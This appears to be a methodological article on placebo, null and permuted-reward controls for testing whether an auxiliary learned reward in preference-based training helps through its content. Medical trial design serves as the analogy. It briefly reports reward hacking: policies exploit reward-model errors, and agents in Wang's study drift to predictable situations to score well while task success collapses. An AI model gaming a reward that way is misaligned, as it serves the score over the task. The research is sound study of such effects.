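# Placebo Controls for Learned Rewards in Preference-Based Alignment

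## What an auxiliary learned reward is, and why it needs a placebo

Preference-based alignment trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. The judgements determine a reward, a number for each output, and training pushes the model toward outputs with higher numbers. Developers often add a second, auxiliary reward, such as a score for style or for the model's own confidence in its answer. If the model then improves, the information in the second reward may not be the cause. To test whether it is, a placebo control repeats the training with a second reward that is applied in the same way and at the same strength but holds no information about which outputs are better.

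Machine learning appears to have no standard protocol or founding paper for this kind of placebo control. Examples are scattered across studies of mathematics training, software agents and brain recordings. Many of these studies are recent preprints, and few involve a reward learned from human preferences.

### From preferences to a reward

A reward model starts from comparisons. In the pipeline that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) survey in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a language model typically writes four to nine responses to one prompt, human labellers rank them, and the ranking breaks up into pairs: four responses give six pairs, nine give thirty-six. A second model then learns to give each response y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, ties the scores to the choices:

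P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding any function of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This means a reward of 5 on one prompt is no evidence of a better answer than a reward of 3 on another. A reward model stores what it has learned in how it orders and spaces responses to the same prompt, so a placebo has to destroy that order and spacing.

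The reward model may also have learned the wrong thing. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chatbot replies. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they added four simple measurements as inputs (length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt), every model improved, and the best reached 0.84. People's choices therefore seem to correlate somewhat with surface features, and a reward model can learn those features instead of quality.

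### From a reward to a changed policy

The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward can be made to act on it in several ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored higher than a companion network predicted. PPO clips the update, so one batch gives little incentive to change a probability by much.

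Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the companion network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is called group normalization. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's mean.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Researchers can still use an extra score to decide which response in each pair counts as preferred.

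Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Because it doesn't update the policy, it takes little compute to check what a score can select for before anyone trains on it.

PPO and GRPO usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The penalty is needed because reward models have errors, and a policy optimized for long enough learns to exploit them. Wang and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward. A rising score from the reward model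 used in training is therefore weak evidence that the responses improved.

### Adding a second reward

With an auxiliary reward, the policy trains on a sum:

R = R_base + λ · R_aux

An arm of the experiment is one training condition, run with one or more random seeds. Every arm receives the base reward, R_base, as a training signal. The auxiliary learned reward, R_aux, is an extra reward from a learned model or learned scoring rule, and its contribution is in question. Its weight is λ.

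*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports results for the image generator SD-Turbo after training on PickScore, a model of which image people choose, and after training on PickScore mixed with an aesthetic score. Here PickScore is the base reward and the aesthetic score is the auxiliary reward. The aesthetic score ended at 7.43 with the mixture, compared with 6.39 with PickScore alone. PickScore was lower with the mixture, at 22.78 instead of 23.40, and so was CLIP, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt, at 23.61 instead of 26.28. The generator clearly moved toward the added score, but these results don't show whether the aesthetic judgement in that score made the images better. A run with scrambled aesthetic scores would be a natural comparison.

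The other example involves no human preferences. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on 30 competition mathematics problems without the answers. Their base reward is +1 if a response's final answer matches the most common answer among the samples and −1 if it does not. Responses in the majority all get the same base reward, so the auxiliary reward separates them with a score computed from the policy's own token probabilities. One version of the score favours confidence. Another, called UID-Conj, favours responses whose uncertainty varies over the whole course of the reasoning but changes smoothly from one stretch to the next. With λ at 0.1 and a cap on the score, the auxiliary term shifts a reward by at most 0.05, far too little to raise a minority answer's reward above a majority answer's.

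One of Gwak and Ritter's results shows why the control matters. On CriticBench, which tests whether a model can tell sound solutions from flawed ones, the arm with UID-Conj reached 68.00% accuracy, and so did an arm trained with random scores in its place. The arm without any auxiliary reward reached 66.76%, which is 1.24 points lower (95% interval 0.20 to 2.32). Without the random-score arm, a reader would credit the uncertainty score for that difference.

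The uncertainty score did better on four mathematics and science benchmarks, averaging 27.59% against 26.00% for the random scores, although the interval for the difference includes zero. All these intervals come from resampling test prompts, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

### The medical placebo

Doctors have the same problem with pills, because a patient who takes one and recovers might have recovered anyway. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* gives two reasons: many illnesses pass or fluctuate by themselves, and people tend to seek care when their symptoms are worse than usual, so their symptoms are likely to be milder at the next measurement with or without treatment.

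A trial against no treatment accounts for both, since the untreated group improves for these reasons too. Any further improvement could come from the drug's chemistry, or from the expectation of relief and the attention patients receive. Giving the control group an inert pill that looks like the drug mostly separates these explanations, because both groups take a pill and neither knows which kind it has. Harris (2021), in *When the placebo effect is not an effect*, describes the ideal for surgery as a trial in which the two groups differ only in the specific part of the procedure under test.

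The untreated group remains useful even then, because patients on a placebo may improve for other reasons. Kirsch, in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, describes an estimate he made with Guy Sapirstein, in which untreated groups showed 25% of the improvement seen in patients on antidepressants, and placebo groups showed 75%. By that estimate, the placebo effect accounts for half of the improvement on antidepressants and the drug for a quarter. The untreated groups came from psychotherapy studies, though, so differences between the trials may account for part of the split. Trials that include untreated, placebo and treatment groups avoid this weakness, and Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, collected 37 of them, with 2,900 patients, to separate the contributions.

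Patients can sometimes tell whether they were given the drug or an inert pill. If the drug dries the mouth and the sugar pill does not, people in the drug group work out what they are taking, and their expectations rise. An active placebo causes similar side effects without treating the illness. Some antidepressant trials used atropine as an active placebo because it dries the mouth.

### What carries over to training

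The base reward corresponds to the usual care that every patient gets. The no-auxiliary arm, which is the same training without the auxiliary reward, corresponds to the untreated group. It accounts for what the base reward and the extra training steps would have achieved anyway. The placebo reward corresponds to the inert pill.

The content of a learned reward, meaning its information about which responses are better, corresponds to a drug's active ingredient. Everything else about the reward is delivery: its scale, spread, timing, position in the output and the loss through which it acts. In medicine, a vehicle group comes close to separating the two. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations from stroke researchers, defines it as a group that receives only the saline or gel that carries the experimental compound.

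Learned rewards can also have side effects, as drugs do. If a learned reward makes responses longer, a placebo reward that doesn't change their length is like a sugar pill used as the control for a drug that causes dry mouth. The experimenter may need a placebo that also lengthens responses.

A placebo reward differs from a medical placebo because a policy has no expectations about its treatment, so there is nothing to blind. A sugar pill can be chemically inert and still affect patients through their beliefs. A reward affects a policy only through the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the policy's weights. If a placebo reward is the same for every response in a group, GRPO subtracts it along with the group mean, and it has no effect. If it varies within the group, it is always more like an active drug than a sugar pill, because it makes some responses more likely at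 the expense of others, whether or not the variation means anything.

Evidence from a related technique suggests that this activity can be large. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and added an auxiliary loss for predicting what the agent would observe next. With true observations as the targets, success reached 68.6% for one random seed and 57.9% for another. Success was higher with shuffled or random text as the targets, averaging 78.8% for the first seed and reaching 67.9% in the only such run for the second. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two seeds in a single-author preprint, and the signal was a loss rather than a reward.

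A placebo that affects the model can also harm it, and a worthless learned reward would then beat the placebo. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) had to rule out a similar problem. The study compared language-model copies that had control over their rewards with "yoked" copies that lacked it. It also included reference copies that did no reward learning, to show whether any gap arose because control helped or because lacking it hurt. Over eight starting checkpoints, the copies with control gained 3.24 points more than the yoked copies, which gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies (interval −0.22 to 1.50). Lack of control had therefore done little or no harm, and the 3.24 points were mostly a benefit of having control.

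### Names for the controls

The terminology is inconsistent. Wang uses "placebo" for the meaningless text targets just described, which are not rewards, and "null" for an experiment that found no effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "random reward" for a coin toss that replaces the correctness reward, so that no base reward remains. Gwak and Ritter's study instead adds random scores to a base reward.

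Studies with brain data add their own terms. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) pairs sentences with the wrong brain responses and calls this arm "shuffled". It credits the brain data with a benefit only if the real pairing beats both of its controls. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) permutes brain images in much the same way but calls the control "Brain Preserving". The term "placebo" is imprecise in medicine too. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* notes that supposedly inactive placebos can have specific effects, especially on pain.

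The terms below keep the arms apart. The constant c is the same for every response.

| Arm or reward | What the policy trains on | What it has in common with the learned-reward arm |
|---|---|---|
| No-auxiliary arm | R_base | The base reward and the training itself |
| Null reward | R_base + λ · c, where c may be zero | The same, since a constant cannot favour any response over its siblings |
| Placebo reward | R_base + λ · a score without the content | The delivery as well |
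| Permuted reward | A placebo reward built from the learned reward's own values, in random order among responses or positions | The delivery, down to the exact set of values |

By these definitions, Gwak and Ritter's random scores are a loose placebo reward. They say that a control that permutes the realized auxiliary terms among the responses that agree with the majority would isolate the content more closely.

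### Three suspects

A control has to account for three explanations of a model's improvement other than the content of the learned reward. The first is length, because a reward that scores longer answers higher can improve a model's results by making it write more. The second is randomness, because some models improve even when a coin toss decides the reward, as in the experiments of Mao and colleagues. The third is spatial structure. A reward spread over the words of a text or the regions of an image has a pattern that plain noise lacks, which is why *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), a study of decoding words from brain recordings, added a shuffled control to its noise control.

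## Decide what the comparison should show

The choice of control group affects what anyone can infer from a drug trial, as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) points out at the start. The same is true of training. A learned reward can look valuable next to one control and worthless next to another, so it helps to decide what the comparison should show before choosing the arms.

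### What each pair of arms estimates

A full experiment has five arms. Each letter below stands for an arm's average score on the outcome, such as the share of problems solved or the share of responses that human judges prefer.

- U: the untrained model, before any of this training
- N: the no-auxiliary arm, with the base reward only
- C: the null arm, with the base reward plus a constant
- P: the placebo arm, with the base reward plus a score without content
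- L: the learned-reward arm

| Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| N − U | The effect of the base reward and the training itself |
| C − N | The effect of adding a reward term that never varies |
| P − C | The effect of delivery: rewards that vary but carry no content |
| L − P | The effect of content, given this delivery |
| L − N | The effect of the whole auxiliary reward, content and delivery together |

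The first four differences add up to L − U, the total gain from training. Under GRPO, C − N should be zero apart from random variation between runs, because group normalization removes a constant. A larger gap suggests an unintended difference in the code, such as a cap on the total reward that some responses reach only when the constant is added. Under PPO, the constant may have a small effect early in training, until the companion network's predictions account for it.

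Each difference is an estimand, the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate. Its full definition includes the starting model, the prompts, the length of training and the outcome measure. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), removing a component shows what it contributes on one benchmark. It doesn't show that the component would help on another benchmark, or that its effect is independent of the other components.

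Training experiments have one advantage over medicine, because researchers can copy a model and start all the arms from identical weights. Every patient, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, has one potential outcome with the treatment and another without it, and nobody can observe both. Training results still vary by chance with the random seed, so the letters stand for averages over several runs.

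### Influence, benefit and attribution

Three claims about a learned reward are easy to confuse. Influence means the reward changed what the policy does. Benefit means the reward improved the outcome, so L is higher than N. Attribution means the improvement came from the reward's content, which requires L to be higher than both N and P.

Influence is usually the easiest to show. Adding an aesthetic reward raised the aesthetic score of SD-Turbo's images, which was enough to show that the reward had influenced the generator. But equal outcomes don't rule out influence. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, models that had control over earlier rewards learned a later task faster, a change that a conventional evaluation may miss.

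In Wang's experiments with household agents, an auxiliary reward changed the agents' behavior without improving their performance, so there was no benefit to attribute to its content. Wang used the prediction of the next observation as an auxiliary loss and also tried it as a reward. At each step, the agent wrote down what it expected to see next, and a rule checked the prediction. The agent then received a tenth of the change in its accuracy since the previous step. The agents' predictions became perfect, but their success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.5% for agents without the prediction reward, because they had drifted toward familiar, predictable situations instead of completing tasks.

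The prediction reward's small weight didn't prevent this. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all, and most of the remaining variation comes from the prediction reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales that variation up to full strength. Success still collapsed when Wang cut the weight to a tenth of its original value.

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and the results show how closely N has to match L. Without the division, agents completed 51.6% of tasks with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it, compared with 49.5% in the ordinary arm. The change in normalization therefore explains the prediction reward's apparent gain over the ordinary arm, at least in these single runs.

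Wang's auxiliary loss improved scores, but there is no reason to attribute the gain to learning to predict the world. With true observations as targets, the loss beat the matching arms without it by 25.7, 17.2 and 3.5 points for three random seeds, and the meaningless text targets did even better.

L can also be higher than P when the learned reward has no benefit. In another arm, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values of matching variance, and success fell to 23.4%. A learned reward that left success at the ordinary 49.5% would have beaten this placebo by 26 points without improving the agents. An experiment with only a learned-reward arm and a placebo arm therefore can't show that the reward helps.

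### What "True minus Random" measures

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, examines what a comparison with a random reward actually measures. The setting is mathematics with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each final answer, so the study involves no learned preferences. Its four conditions replace the whole reward and have no base reward underneath:

- Frozen: no training, with accuracy a_F
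- Random: a coin toss decides each reward, with accuracy a_R
- Spurious: a response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise, with accuracy a_S
- True: a response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with accuracy a_T

The Spurious reward needs no answer key. It is close to the base reward that Gwak and Ritter used. Gao splits the total gain from training, a_T − a_F, into three parts:

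- the null effect, a_R − a_F, which is whatever random rewards change
- self-consistency elicitation, a_S − a_R, which is the gain from making the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often
- reward design, a_T − a_S, which is the gain from knowing which answers are correct

The split is a telescoping identity. In the sum of the three parts, a_R and a_S each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

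According to Gao, researchers commonly interpret True minus Random, a_T − a_R, as the value of the verifier. But this difference includes the effects of both elicitation and reward design. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem, six with the same correct answer and two with wrong ones. The True and Spurious rewards are identical, so on this problem the verifier adds nothing beyond a majority vote. If instead six responses share a wrong answer and two are correct, the Spurious reward goes to the six and the True reward to the two, so the verifier matters a great deal.

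The balance should therefore depend on how often the model's most common answer is right, which Gao calls prior strength. Gao varied it in a simulator:

| Prior strength | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen accuracy | 0.169 | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.596 | 0.762 |
| Null effect | −0.003 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Elicitation | −0.076 | −0.053 | 0.079 | 0.171 | 0.116 |
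| Reward design | 0.269 | 0.348 | 0.207 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| True minus Random | 0.193 | 0.295 | 0.287 | 0.218 | 0.122 |
| Reward-design share of True minus Random | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

At a prior strength of 0.20, the frozen model scores 0.169 and the model trained on Random rewards scores 0.166. The Spurious reward gives a lower score, 0.090, because the majority is usually wrong and training reinforces its errors. The True reward gives 0.359. True minus Spurious is 0.359 − 0.090 = 0.269, and True minus Random is 0.359 − 0.166 = 0.193, so the reward-design share is 0.269 / 0.193 = 1.39.

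The verifier's share can reach 139% because elicitation is negative at this prior strength. The verifier's contribution is measured from the Spurious score of 0.090, which is below the Random score. At a prior strength of 0.80, the share is only 5%, and a majority vote produces nearly all of the gain.

### How much of Gao's result holds up

The identity proves very little by itself, because it holds for any four numbers, whatever the third condition rewards. Elicitation is the gain from training on majority votes, which the True arm never did, so it isn't literally part of that arm's gain. Subtracting it shows what the answer key adds beyond a majority-vote reward, which doesn't need the key. This is useful to know, but the result depends on which reward the experimenter picks for the comparison.

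Most of the numbers come from a tabular simulator that describes each problem with a single value, the probability that the model's most common answer is right. Gao's explanation for the change of sign depends only on that value, so the simulator's results were always likely to fit that explanation.

The simulated results are also inconsistent. The table shows negative elicitation at prior strengths of 0.20 and 0.35, but a separate run at 0.25 gave +0.006 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.013). At 0.80, the table shows 0.116, but the separate run gave 0.093, with an interval of 0.088 to 0.097 that excludes the table's value. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

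Gao also reports "re-audits" of two published results. In one, elicitation accounts for 98% of True minus Random, and in the other, reward design accounts for 118%. Both are simulations that use no data from the published training runs. They simulate a "Qwen-Math-like" family with a prior strength of 0.80 and an "OLMo/Llama-like" family with 0.35, so they mostly repeat two columns of the table.

One check with a real model used best-of-N selection instead of training. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, answered 24 grade-school mathematics problems six times each. Single answers were right 35.4% of the time and majority answers 45.8%. For 70.8% of the problems, at least one of the six answers was right. Gao counts the gain from single to majority answers as elicitation and the remaining gain as reward design, which makes reward design 71% of the total. But reaching 70.8% requires selecting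 answers with the test's answer key, which a trained policy doesn't have when it takes a test. The check also can't show whether random rewards have any effect, because the Frozen and Random conditions are the same without training.

Gao trained two small models with GRPO for 80 steps and tested them on 50 problems, so each problem is worth 0.02. Elicitation was +0.04 (two problems gained) for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Gao labels the strong-prior model, and −0.02 (one problem lost) for Llama-3.2-1B, the weak-prior model. Gao acknowledges noise of a few points and relies on the signs of the effects, but a difference of one problem is too small to establish a sign.

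The "weak" and "strong" labels are also doubtful. Before training, the "weak" Llama scored 0.50 and the "strong" Qwen 0.44. Gao suggests estimating prior strength from the accuracy of single answers, and by that method both models fall between the weak and strong ranges.

Random rewards had no effect on Qwen and lowered Llama's score by one problem, which fits the simulator. But coin-toss rewards raised some real models' scores in experiments by Mao and colleagues. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the view that such gains occur only in Qwen-Math models, whose training data may have included the test problems. If a random reward helps, True minus Random understates the total gain from training, and the null effect needs its own explanation.

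The design applies to preference rewards better than the numerical results do. If the placebo carries no information, the comparison measures the effect of all the information in the learned reward, including any that could have come from a signal that is much easier to obtain. For example, a reward model that mostly favours responses in which the policy is already confident could easily beat a random placebo, even if the human judgements behind it added almost nothing. Showing that the judgements matter would require another arm that uses the policy's own confidence as the auxiliary reward.

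### When the effect doesn't carry over to another model

Others can reuse the difference L − P only if effects are additive. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* defines additivity for drugs: on average, the response to a treatment equals the response to a placebo plus the treatment effect. The treatment effect must also stay the same whether the placebo effect is large or small.

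Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, tested this with hydroxyzine, a drug that causes drowsiness. They gave healthy volunteers either the drug or a placebo, and told them either the truth or the opposite. This let them estimate separately the effect of the drug alone and the effect of only believing one had taken it. The two effects on drowsiness, totalled over seven hours, summed to 99.1, but the effect was 139.7 when volunteers took the drug and knew it.

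*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite for the painkiller lidocaine. The separate drug and placebo effects summed to 6,279 on the study's pain measure, but the combined effect was only 5,455. The evidence for a gap was borderline (p = 0.049) and came from the participants with large placebo effects. A ceiling on pain relief may be part of the reason, since the drug can't relieve pain that the placebo effect has already removed.

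A policy can also reach a ceiling during training. If a placebo reward raises a model's score from 60% to 90%, the learned reward's content can add at most 10 points. The same content might add 30 points to a model that stays at 60% with the placebo.

Training also has no equivalent of the hidden injection that Lund and colleagues used to give participants the drug without their knowledge. Content can reach a policy only through some form of delivery, so nobody can measure the effect of content alone. L − P is always the effect under one particular delivery, and it may change with the weight λ or the spread of the scores.

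The effect can also depend on the starting model. Gao tested this by simulating the True and Spurious rewards at prior strengths of 0.80 and 0.35, and decided in advance that an interaction of 0.03 or more would rule out additivity. The interaction was −0.089, almost as large as the average effect of the reward, 0.091. Gao gives the ratio of these two numbers as 0.385, but that is the interaction divided by the effect of prior strength, 0.231. The correct ratio is about 0.98, which makes the case against additivity stronger.

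The table shows how large an error this can cause. At a prior strength of 0.80, True minus Random is 0.122. At 0.35, the Random condition scores 0.298. Carrying the effect over therefore predicts a True score of 0.298 + 0.122 = 0.420, but the simulator's True score is 0.593.

Mao and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in real models. They compared two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after further training on more focused data. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints trained on the same stored responses with the same coin-toss rewards. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since even a reward without content has such different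 effects, a placebo arm from one model can't serve as the control for another.

The mix of prompts also matters for preference rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people value more in summaries than in creative writing. A reward that learned from summaries to favour short answers could improve summaries and damage stories. Its content effect would depend on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

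### Whether the cause matters if the recipe works

A company that only wants a better model may not care why a reward helped. If L − N is worth the cost, it can use the reward without the added expense of a placebo arm. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes papers that leave the source of their gains unclear, but concedes that removing components one by one can be impractical and isn't always necessary for understanding a method.

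Medicine has a well-developed version of this argument. In 1967 the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test how a treatment works, from pragmatic trials, which help doctors choose between treatments. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* describes their example, a cancer treatment in which 30 days of chemotherapy prepare the patient for radiotherapy. An explanatory trial would also delay the control group's radiotherapy until day 31, so that only the chemotherapy differs. A pragmatic trial would start the control group's radiotherapy at once, because doctors would have no reason to delay it for patients who aren't getting chemotherapy.

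A deployer's no-auxiliary arm should be pragmatic in the same way. If the learned reward requires paying for preference labels and extra computation, the fair alternative is whatever the company would otherwise spend that money on, perhaps longer training on the base reward. Training this arm for the same number of steps as the learned-reward arm makes it a better control for explaining the effect, but may overstate the learned reward's value for money.

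Anyone who wants to improve the reward, scale it up or explain why it works needs the placebo. If P matches L, collecting more preference labels to make the reward more accurate is probably a waste of money. The content can also turn from useless to harmful as models grow. When Wang moved the auxiliary loss from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, two of three runs with the true targets at full weight collapsed to zero success, and the third reached 85.0%. The one run with shuffled targets did not collapse and reached 79.3%. With so few runs this could be chance, but someone scaling up that recipe would want to know the shuffled result.

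Deployers are often in this position too, because they tend to reuse a recipe on their next model after measuring L − N on the old one. If a placebo had matched the learned reward on the old model, they could have considered dropping the preference labels.

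## Build the placebo reward and match its strength

The table compares seven ways to build a placebo reward, most of which remove something besides the content. A reward has a consistent direction if it favours the same kinds of response throughout training, so the policy can learn to produce more of them.

| Auxiliary reward | Preserves | Destroys | Consistent direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or a constant | The base reward and the training steps | All variation between responses | No |
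| Fresh random noise | Variation between responses, with the right spread if the experimenter sets it | The content, and the ties and shape of the learned values | No |
| A fixed arbitrary function of the response, such as an untrained network | Consistency, since the same response always gets the same score | The content, and the spread unless the experimenter rescales it | Yes |
| Learned values permuted within a prompt's group | The exact set of values in each group | The link between values and responses | No |
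| Learned values permuted across prompts | The exact set of values in the batch | The same link, and each group's own mean and spread | No |
| A reward model retrained on shuffled preference labels | The architecture, the training texts and consistency | The link between the texts and people's choices, and usually the spread | Yes |
| Rewards yoked to (copied from) another run | The number and timing of rewards over the whole run | The link between rewards and the policy's own responses | No |

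### Constants and noise

A constant placebo reward only tests whether the code treats an arm differently when it has a second reward term. GRPO multiplies each response's update by its advantage, which is its normalized reward. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training.

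Fresh noise gives a response a new random score each time it is scored, while a fixed arbitrary function always gives it the same score. Neither score depends on quality, but they affect a policy very differently. Suppose a policy writes either response A or response B to a prompt, and each update moves it one step toward whichever scored higher. With fresh noise, A and B are equally likely to score higher at each update, so most of the steps cancel, and after 100 updates the policy is typically about 10 steps from where it started, in either direction. With a fixed function that scores A higher, the policy moves 100 steps toward A.

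The same point holds for any policy π. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more probable. If the reward is noise ε with mean zero and independent of y, the expected update E[ε ∇log π(y)] is zero. If the reward is a fixed function h, the expected update is E[h(y) ∇log π(y)], which is the gradient of the policy's average score under h. Training on a fixed function therefore raises that score, even if the function is meaningless.

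One run with fresh noise is poor evidence because the effect of noise varies from run to run. Mao and colleagues, who trained on coin-toss rewards, point out that a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses, so the average can improve even when most runs get worse.

A hash, which maps each text to a fixed but arbitrary number, behaves almost exactly like fresh noise in online training. A policy that writes several hundred words almost never repeats a response, and a hash gives near-identical responses unrelated scores, so there is nothing to learn. An untrained network is a better choice because it tends to give similar texts similar scores. It may happen to favor some surface feature, such as length or a particular word, so the experimenter should use a different random network for each seed.

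### Permuting the learned values

Gwak and Ritter give a formula for the permuted reward in their setting. Let M be the set of responses to a prompt that agree with the majority answer. Let b_i be the auxiliary term of response i, after subtracting the mean over M and capping the result. For a random permutation π of M:

b_i^perm = b_π(i) if i is in M, and 0 otherwise

Permuting the rewards within a group randomizes which response gets which reward but preserves the set of rewards, and therefore the mean, the standard deviation and the set of normalized advantages. Their tables include an arm with independent uniform random scores but none with permuted scores, and they explain that uniform scores are a looser match because they don't reproduce the ties or the spread of the real ones.

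The UID-Conj score multiplies two rankings, each between 0 and 1, so a uniform score can be a poor match for it. If the two rankings were independent, their product would have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for a uniform score, and it would have many low values and a few high ones. An experimenter can correct the spread with a multiplier, but the shape would still differ.

Permutations that return a response's own score should be allowed. Over all permutations, each response's expected score is the group average, so on average the reward favours no response. If no response can keep its own score, the best response can never receive the highest one. With scores centred on zero, a response that scored b then receives −b/(n − 1) on average in a group of n, which is a weakened learned reward with its sign reversed. In a group of two, it is the full learned reward with its sign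 reversed.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran such a permutation with human preferences. The study fine-tuned models on responses weighted by preference, in four combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, it also trained ten controls, each with the same weights randomly reassigned among the responses to each prompt. In all four combinations, the real weights increased the models' lean toward preferred responses more than any of the ten reassignments did. Uninformative weights would beat all ten in any one combination only about one time in eleven.

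All forty permutations of the weights made the models worse at predicting human responses than equal weights did. The real weights also made them worse, but by no more than any permutation did. A comparison with equal weights alone would have made human preferences look responsible for a decline that seems to come from uneven weighting in general.

Permuting across prompts is usually worse, because a reward model's scores are only comparable within a prompt. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 5.0 and 5.2, and two responses to another score 1.0 and 1.2. Permuting across prompts may put 5.0 and 1.2 in the same group, which increases the range from 0.2 to 3.8. If the placebo is then added to a base reward, it would outweigh the base. Subtracting each prompt's mean before permuting removes most of this problem.

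Another remedy is to move whole groups of scores from one prompt to another. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) did something similar with models that predict people's choices in a repeated task. Its main edit replaced each participant's rewards with another participant's full sequence, in its original order. The study also tried replacing every reward with 50 or with a placeholder, and deleting the rewards. The size of the measured effect depended on the edit, even for simulated choices whose true rule was known. The study did not train a policy, but two reasonable ways of building a placebo arm can probably also give different answers.

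### Retraining the reward model

To build a placebo from shuffled labels, an experimenter flips a coin for each preference pair to decide which response counts as preferred, then trains a reward model on the result. This model has the same architecture as the real one and is trained on the same texts. It can't predict people's choices on new pairs, but it gives any response the same score each time, so it works as a trained arbitrary function.

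When labels are random, the best prediction for a new pair is 50%, and a reward model that has learned this scores all responses almost equally. Its scores therefore need rescaling to match the spread of the real reward's scores. One shuffle of the labels may also favour some feature by chance, so it helps to train several placebo models, each on a different shuffle.

A retrained placebo can also isolate one change to a reward model. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy responds when its reward model is edited to score headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources higher or lower. They trained every reward model, including the placebo, on the same 5,997 pairs of responses and varied only the labels. For a pair whose scores differed by Δ under the original reward model, the placebo's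 label was sigmoid(Δ), the probability that the original model already implied. An edited model's label was sigmoid(Δ + δ) on pairs that isolated the chosen feature, so a δ of 4 raised the reward for that feature by four raw points.

This placebo keeps all of the original reward model's judgements, so it controls for any effects of retraining but can't show whether those judgements are good. With the first placebo recipe, 30% to 42% of the policies' responses hit the length limit after 50 steps. After a change to the mix of training pairs, responses averaged 489 tokens with the placebo and 487 with the original. Anyone who retrains a reward model as a control should compare response lengths in the same way.

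### Rewards copied from another run

Yoking comes from animal experiments. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. A day later, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape from a box, and most of their partners did not. Russell Church had already criticized yoked designs in 1964 because the two animals are different individuals, and the timing of each shock always fits the animal that controls it better than its partner. Testing more pairs doesn't remove that bias.

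Two copies of a language model start out identical, which removes the problem. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Marc-André Schulz had pairs of Qwen3-0.6B copies play a game with two button presses. One copy in each pair received a reward 90% of the time after pressing B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Both copies also received a small penalty for pressing B first. Both then learned a new task, and Schulz measured how fast they improved. In the first eight pairs, the copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). Four pairs based on the larger Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar gap of 3.90 points.

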